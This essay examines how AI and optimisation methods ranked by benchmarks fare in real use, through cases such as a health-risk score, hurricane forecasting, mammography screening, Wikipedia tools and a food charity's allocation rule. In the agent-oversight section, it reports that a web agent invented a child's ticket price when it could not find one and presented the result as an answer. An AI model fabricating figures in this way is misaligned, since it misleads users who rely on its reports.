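| | Chronic conditions | Yearly cost of care |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who sees doctors easily | 5 | $9,000 |
| Beth, who has trouble seeing one | 5 | $6,000 |
| Carol, who sees doctors easily | 3 | $7,000 |

A program that predicted cost perfectly would select Ann and Carol, although Beth is sicker than Carol. Better cost predictions would not help Beth, because the program would still score patients by cost instead of by how sick they are. If a hospital chose between two programs by how well they predicted costs, it could easily reject the one that was better at finding sick people.

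### Hurricane tracks

Forecasters measure a hurricane model's track error as the distance between where it put the storm's centre and where the centre really went. To compare models fairly, they also need to know how hard the storms were to predict. They therefore compare each model's error with that of a simple baseline, which assumes that a storm will keep moving as it has been and behave like past storms:

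skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

If the baseline is 200 km out and a model is 80 km out, the model's skill is 60%.

Google DeepMind's AI model had the highest track skill of the main models in the 2025 Atlantic season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center's official forecast came second and a blend of conventional models third. DeepMind's model was ahead again in 2026, although its 2025 result might have been luck and the optimizer's curse gives reason to expect a season's winner to do less well in the next. By early September 2026, it had beaten the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

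Developers cannot train a model on storms that haven't happened yet, so each season is a new test. DeepMind had developed the model further in the meantime, but the result is still unusually good evidence that a ranking can last. The gains are also large enough to matter. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that its three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that had previously taken about a decade.

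The model also fits into forecasters' existing work, since they already consulted several models before issuing a forecast. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall in Jamaica* (2026) describes how they used it for a storm of the highest category, but this is the company's own account of a single storm. Besides the storm's path, people need to know how strong the wind will be and whether to leave home. Even an accurate forecast doesn't protect people who don't hear it or have no way to leave.

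### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each image. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening: fewer missed cancer cases* notes that radiologists who read mammograms are in short supply.

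The trial aimed to find cancers with less work and without missing more of them. Its main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results.

| | With AI | Without AI |
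|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI thus found a larger share of the cancers and raised no more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that, in earlier results, AI had cut the work of reading images by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than the standard method.

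The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% makes the benefit look more certain than it is. The share found at screening is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The detection rates, worked out from the table, were about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more cancers found, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment.

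Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence among these cases because it randomly assigned real patients and compared the whole method with the one it would replace. It tested only one AI program, so it cannot show whether the program with the best score on recorded mammograms would also find the most cancers in a clinic.

### Why some successes carried over

One possible explanation is that success on a measure carries over when the measure is close to the goal and few people have to change what they do. The table applies this explanation to the cases.

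| Case | Was the measure close to the goal? | Who had to change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston start times | Partly | Families at most schools | Withdrawn |
| Boston bus routes | Partly | Mainly drivers and some pupils | Used after adjustments |
| Louisville buses | No | Drivers, pupils and schools | Broke down on the first day |
| Amazon routes | Partly | Drivers | Drivers departed from them |
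| Thai eye screening | Yes, for clear images | Nurses and patients | Accurate, but hard to fit into clinics |
| Health-risk score | No | Hardly anyone | Overlooked sick patients |
| Hurricane model | Yes, for tracks | Hardly anyone | Beat official forecasts |
| Swedish mammography | Yes | Radiologists | Found more cancers |

The two conditions seem to matter separately. The health-risk score required almost no one to do anything new and still failed, because cost was a poor proxy for illness. The Thai program was good at the task that mattered, but the clinics had trouble using it. Of the two Boston projects, only the one that disrupted family life less survived. That comparison is the most informative, because the same researchers worked on both projects for the same district at about the same time.

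The explanation fits these cases well partly because it is flexible. Swedish radiologists had to change how they read images, and someone told only that the trial had failed could have blamed that change. A fairer test would classify new projects before anyone knew their outcomes.

How success was measured may also explain much of the difference. The scores for DeepMind's model came from live storms, and those for the Swedish program came from women who attended screening. Their success carried over easily because it had already been measured in practice. The Boston plan's results came from a model of the city, and the Thai program's early results came from stored photographs. On this view, buyers in any field should look for scores from real use.

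### Which cases people hear about

Eight cases can't show how often the best method on a measure fails in practice, because nobody chose them at random. A school district makes national news when its new bus routes leave children stranded until 10 p.m., but rarely when the routes work as planned. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt an optimised plan and 100 of the plans fail. If someone writes about half of the failures and 2% of the successes, readers will see 50 failures and 18 successes, so nearly three quarters of the published cases will be failures even though 90% of the plans worked.

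Companies have the opposite incentive. For example, AlphaRoute's website listed school districts as partners, but several told Loller and colleagues that they no longer worked with the company or had never been its customers. Columbus and Cincinnati had both had trouble with its routes the year before, and the news had covered it, but Louisville's district never checked the company's references, according to the auditors. A buyer will probably be too pessimistic after reading only news reports and too optimistic after reading only suppliers' websites.

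It can also be unclear whether a case was a failure. Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab helped write a newspaper article against Boston's planned school start times and celebrated when the district withdrew them. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he describes changing his mind after meeting the researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although about 15% of families in the school system were white. The existing start times were unfair mainly to poorer families, and the new plan would have corrected some of the unfairness. Ito suspects that families who stood to gain from the plan followed it less closely than those who stood to lose.

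Ito may well be right that the plan was better for most people than the existing timetable. The numbers on sleep and late finishes support this, and the size of a protest is a poor measure of how many people a plan would harm. But he heard the case for the plan from its designers, and a photograph can't show which families would have struggled to pay for an extra hour of childcare. Poorer parents who could not leave work to protest might also have found it hardest to collect a child at 1:30 p.m., when some schools would have finished. Because the district never tried the new times, nobody could compare pupils' sleep or parents' costs before and after.

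## Value-sensitive design: asking the people affected

Parents in Boston objected to the new school timetable after the district had announced it. Value-sensitive design is a method for discovering such objections while designers can still act on them. The information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life.

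Designers begin by listing the people a technology affects. Direct stakeholders, such as a nurse who types into a hospital's record system, use the technology or its results. Indirect stakeholders, such as the patient she types about, are affected by it without using it. A trial with users would leave out the patient, although a leak of the records could harm the patient more than anyone else.

The designers then carry out three kinds of investigation, and return to each as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they work out which values are at stake and which conflict. In the empirical one, they interview, survey or observe people, and later check how the design affects them. In the technical one, they study which features help or harm those values and change the features accordingly.

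Some of the people affected may not want the technology at all. *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how officials in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to use pupils' data to predict which children were likely to become delinquent. The officials had not consulted residents, and the plan ended after a public outcry. A benchmark that ranks prediction programs does not include the option of using none.

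### Recruiting Wikipedia editors

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, used the method to design a program that would suggest new members for WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who work together on Wikipedia articles about one subject. Wikipedia once had about 2,157 WikiProjects, but only 506 were active in July 2017.

Their conceptual work identified three stakeholders: the organisers who would use the program, the newcomers it would suggest, and Wikipedia as a whole. The organisers preferred experienced editors, who could contribute at once, but Wikipedia was losing beginners and needed to keep more of them.

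For the empirical part, the team posted questions to 23 projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Many liked the idea of recommendations but wanted to send the invitations themselves. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The team relied on earlier research about newcomers instead of surveying them.

The team designed the program around these answers. It suggested recruits and left the invitations to the organisers. It ranked beginners separately so that experienced editors would not crowd them out. Because people disagreed about what makes a good recruit, the team built four algorithms and let organisers rate the results.

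| What the algorithm looked for | Average rating out of 5 | Share invited |
|---|---|---|
| Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Edits to the same articles as current members | 2.76 | 28% |
| Interest in similar broad subjects | 2.36 | 16% |
| Messages to current members | 2.33 | 22% |

After the first batch, organisers complained that some of the suggested editors were vandals. The team then filtered out anyone Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. Over six months, 16 organisers received 385 suggestions and sent 100 invitations. Beginners and experienced editors were almost equally likely to be invited.

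The organisers' favourite algorithm may not have been the best. An earlier analysis of 15 years of records found that newcomers with personal ties to a project's members also did well there, yet organisers gave the lowest rating to the algorithm that looked for such ties. Zhu and colleagues compared the algorithms by ratings and invitations, but not by how much the recruits later contributed.

The researchers did measure what happened after an invitation. Newcomers usually lose interest fast. Suitable experienced editors cut their edits to a project's articles by 62% from one week to the next if nobody contacted them, but by only 19% if an organiser invited them. For beginners, an invitation made no measurable difference. A standard invitation that the researchers sent to randomly chosen editors also made no measurable difference.

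The organisers chose whom to invite, so they may have picked people who would have stayed anyway. They invited about a third of the experienced editors they rated. If their choice explained the whole difference, and the editors nobody contacted were otherwise similar, the rated editors they didn't invite should have cut their edits by roughly 84%. Those editors actually cut them by 67%, with a margin of error from 43% to 90%, so we can't tell from these data whether the invitations helped.

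### What Wikipedians wanted from an edit-scoring program

Smith's team interviewed 16 people about ORES, a service that estimates how likely a Wikipedia edit is to be damaging. Other programs use its scores to show volunteers which edits to check. The interviewees included editors, software developers, researchers and staff of the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

Smith and colleagues found no obvious conflicts between these groups, although they had expected them to want different things. People broadly agreed that ORES should save volunteers work, leave final decisions to humans, suit different ways of working, encourage a diverse range of editors and help build trust. But these aims sometimes conflicted with each other. For example, undoing a bad edit within seconds keeps articles clean, but it can drive away a beginner who meant well. One developer suggested leaving such edits for a while,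 since a formatting error that stays up for an hour does little harm.

Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, had deliberately made it less accurate. A record of past warnings helps to predict whether a user's next edit will be bad, but he left these records out because he did not want to look at people's "rap sheets". He estimated that this almost doubled the number of edits reviewers had to check. His choice is defensible, but the reviewers do the extra work and he made the decision himself. ORES also still took account of whether a user was new or unregistered, so it could still be harder on beginners. (Halfaker is a co-author of both Wikipedia studies, though he did not analyse the interviews or write up their results.)

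The best setting for ORES also depended on what happened after it flagged an edit. Editors who checked the flagged edits themselves preferred too many flags to too few. But a developer on Spanish Wikipedia built a program called Patrobot that automatically undid every edit ORES rated as more likely vandalism than not. Patrobot was wrong 75% of the time, and it ran for weeks because the community could not turn it off. At that error rate, a reviewer checking 100 flagged edits would waste some time on 75 good ones, while Patrobot would undo all 75.

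### A food charity's allocation rule

In both Wikipedia projects, designers had to turn people's opinions into a program. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people do more of this themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's dispatchers chose each recipient by hand, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a fairer distribution but feared it would mean longer drives.

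The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time and the local poverty rate. The researchers used each participant's answers to train a model of that person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and the 15 who completed every session chose between their rules and the trained model.

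One man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers to a new set of questions and the model trained on his answers matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he distrusted his case-by-case answers. Choosing by predictive accuracy would have given him the wrong model. A staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she gave more weight to short drives. She chose the model trained on her answers. Her case fits psychologists' finding that people partly construct their preferences as they answer.

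For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, the one ranked *k*th on a ballot gets *m* − *k* points. Participants thought some groups should count for more. Averaging their suggestions gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

These shares can decide who gets the food. Suppose the staff rank a nearby pantry first, one in between second and a distant one in a poor area third, while the other three groups rank them in the opposite order. Each vote gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. The distant pantry gets 2 × 54 = 108 points, the one in between 100 and the nearby one 2 × 46 = 92. If the staff had 51% of the votes, the nearby pantry would win with 102 points and the distant one would come last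 with 98.

Lee and colleagues ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the rule. The typical recipient was in a poorer area, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The feared conflict between fairness and distance therefore did not arise, probably because dispatchers had tended to choose organisations they remembered.

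The dispatchers also knew things that the model left out. One staff member mentioned an organisation that loves peaches because it makes peach pies. Most participants wanted a person to make the final decision, so the program shows the dispatcher its top twelve recommendations with an explanation of each.

### When "good enough" is personal

People can take part in designing a rule only if they know roughly what they want from it. With AI agents that carry out tasks on the web, people often work this out during the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people supervising such an agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

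In the first study, several participants changed the task after seeing partial or complete results. Some added dishes to a food order once they had seen the menu, and others asked for a different format. One participant, who had asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that one of the six was missing but called the result "probably good enough".

Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Daily prices varied, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation: one based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only. A benchmark that accepts only one answer would mark at least two of these as wrong. An agent that asked which calculation the user wanted could serve all three better than one that guessed the benchmark's answer.

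But users can be satisfied with a bad result. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong even by a generous standard. The agent often made up an estimate for a child's ticket when it could not find the price, and only half of the people affected noticed. Overlooking an invented price is a mistake, unlike knowingly accepting five recipes, which reflects a different standard from the benchmark's.

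### Weighting a benchmark by what people want

If people want different things from a method, a benchmark could take its weights from them. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes doing this with conjoint analysis, a technique from market research. People compare imaginary systems, such as a quick one that makes more errors and a slow one that makes fewer, and a statistical model infers how much each feature matters to them. In its simplest form, the proposal comes down to two formulas:

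weight of metric *k* = Σ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ

score of a system = Σ (weight of metric *k*) × (result on metric *k*)

Here *w*ₕₖ is how much group *h* cares about metric *k*, and *a*ₕ is how much that group counts. The weights can be adjusted gradually as people's preferences change. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the developers set all the weights.

Even a perfect survey of what each group wants may not settle which program is better, because the answer can depend on how much weight each group gets. For example, say program P scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for clarity, while Q scores 80 for both. Doctors put 90% of the weight on accuracy, which gives P 86 points and Q 80. Patients weight the two equally, which gives P 70 and Q 80. If doctors' preferences get weight *a* and patients' get 1 − *a*, P's combined score is 70 + 16*a* and Q's is 80, so P scores higher only if *a* is above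 0.625.

Waggoner suggests that *a*ₕ might reflect a group's size or its institutional priority, but gives no rule for choosing between them. There are fewer doctors than patients, but doctors have more authority, so the choice could easily reverse the ranking. The paper leaves conflicts between groups to later work and tests nothing on real people.

The proposal also has a technical problem, because it measures how much a metric matters by adding up the utilities of its possible levels, and that sum depends on where the analyst puts zero. Under one common convention, the utilities for each metric add up to zero, so all metrics would get the same weight. For example, a person's utilities for 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy might be −3, 0 and 3. Market researchers usually avoid this by using the difference in utility between the best and worst levels, which is 6 here.

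### Whose values count?

In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that value-sensitive design lacks an ethical theory. Interviews can show what people value, but not whether those values ought to count or which should take priority when they conflict. Even if everyone on a street wanted a camera system that kept strangers out, it could still be unfair to the strangers.

Zhu and colleagues aim for progress instead of perfection, and cite Amartya Sen's view that people can reduce injustice without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. This approach works well when nearly everyone gains, as with the filter for vandals. It is less helpful for ORES, where leaving out the warnings is kinder to some users but takes up reviewers' time. Designers need a moral argument there, which the method allows them to make but which they won't get from the interviews.

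A second criticism is that designers who start from a list of values may impose it on people with other concerns. Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn drew up such a list, which includes privacy, autonomy, trust and freedom from bias. According to Smith and colleagues, Alan Borning and Michael Muller therefore urged designers to find out how each value matters in a particular setting and to look for values that the list omits. Smith's team did so, and two of the five aims they found, saving volunteers work and suiting different ways of working, are not on the list. They also posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, where editors agreed with the five aims. Still, a list can remind people of dangers they have not yet met. Privacy, for example, is on Friedman and Kahn's list but was not among the five aims.

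### Who takes part

The people who take part are often the easiest to reach. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved outsiders. Most recruited the system's users or the people who labelled its data. Some left out people the system would affect indirectly, such as patients when the tool was for hospital staff.

The food charity's project had the same gap. None of its participants depended on the donated food, and all but one were white. The researchers explained that people who depend on the food usually don't know how it reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Smith's team found it hard to recruit Wikipedia newcomers, and those who had already left after a rude rejection were even less likely to answer.

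A group of 23 people with varied experience would plausibly notice more than an engineer working alone. But consulting them can also make a decision look more legitimate than it is, which critics call "participation washing". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that the field has no shared set of principles, so a buyer learns very little from hearing that a company "involved stakeholders".

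### Back to a single score

Both the Borda rule and Waggoner's benchmark end by adding everything up. A critic of leaderboards could object that this only replaces one fixed weighting with another, and that some values may have no common scale.

A step like this is hard to avoid in a shared decision, because a carload of bread can go to only one place. But the food charity's program also shows how each group ranked a recipient, so the dispatcher can see disagreements that don't show in the total. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and income. Her loss of trust may hurt the charity, but what she learned gave her a specific point to dispute.

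Designers can avoid combining everyone's priorities into one score when people don't need the same answer. Editors can already set their own thresholds in programs that use ORES. Smith and colleagues also suggest letting developers request a model by conditions, for example the one that makes the fewest mistakes about newcomers among models with an overall error rate below 10%. Someone still has to choose the 10% limit, but they don't have to decide how many hours of reviewers' time would justify discouraging one newcomer.

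### Better results, or only more acceptance?

People mostly liked what these projects produced. WikiProject organisers praised the recommendations, and the food charity's participants thought taking part had made the algorithm fairer. But people who have spent hours building something may be inclined to think well of it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured whether users liked a display separately from how well they performed with it. They designed a new display of the agent's work using what they had learned in their first two studies, including users' comments, and tested it with 12 other people in a third. The participants liked how it helped them find their way through the information, and they made correct judgments faster. But they judged 77% of results correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. When they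 accepted a bad result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one.

The food charity's figures are the best evidence of better results, but they come from a simulation, which could not show whether the recipients would have wanted the food or whether volunteers would have signed up for the drives. The participants' rule was also compared only with the dispatchers' choices and with random choice, which produced the most equal distribution of the three, with a Gini index of 32. An engineer who told a program to prefer poor areas and short drives might have done as well as the 23 participants.

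None of these studies compared a design made with stakeholders to one that specialists made alone for the same job. A fair test would give two teams the same problem and budget, let only one consult the people affected, and randomly assign communities to one of the two designs. The equal budget matters because consultation is slow. Zhu's project took nine months and Lee's sessions stretched over a year. That may be worthwhile for a rule that allocates a city's surplus food, but probably not for choosing an office's dictation software.
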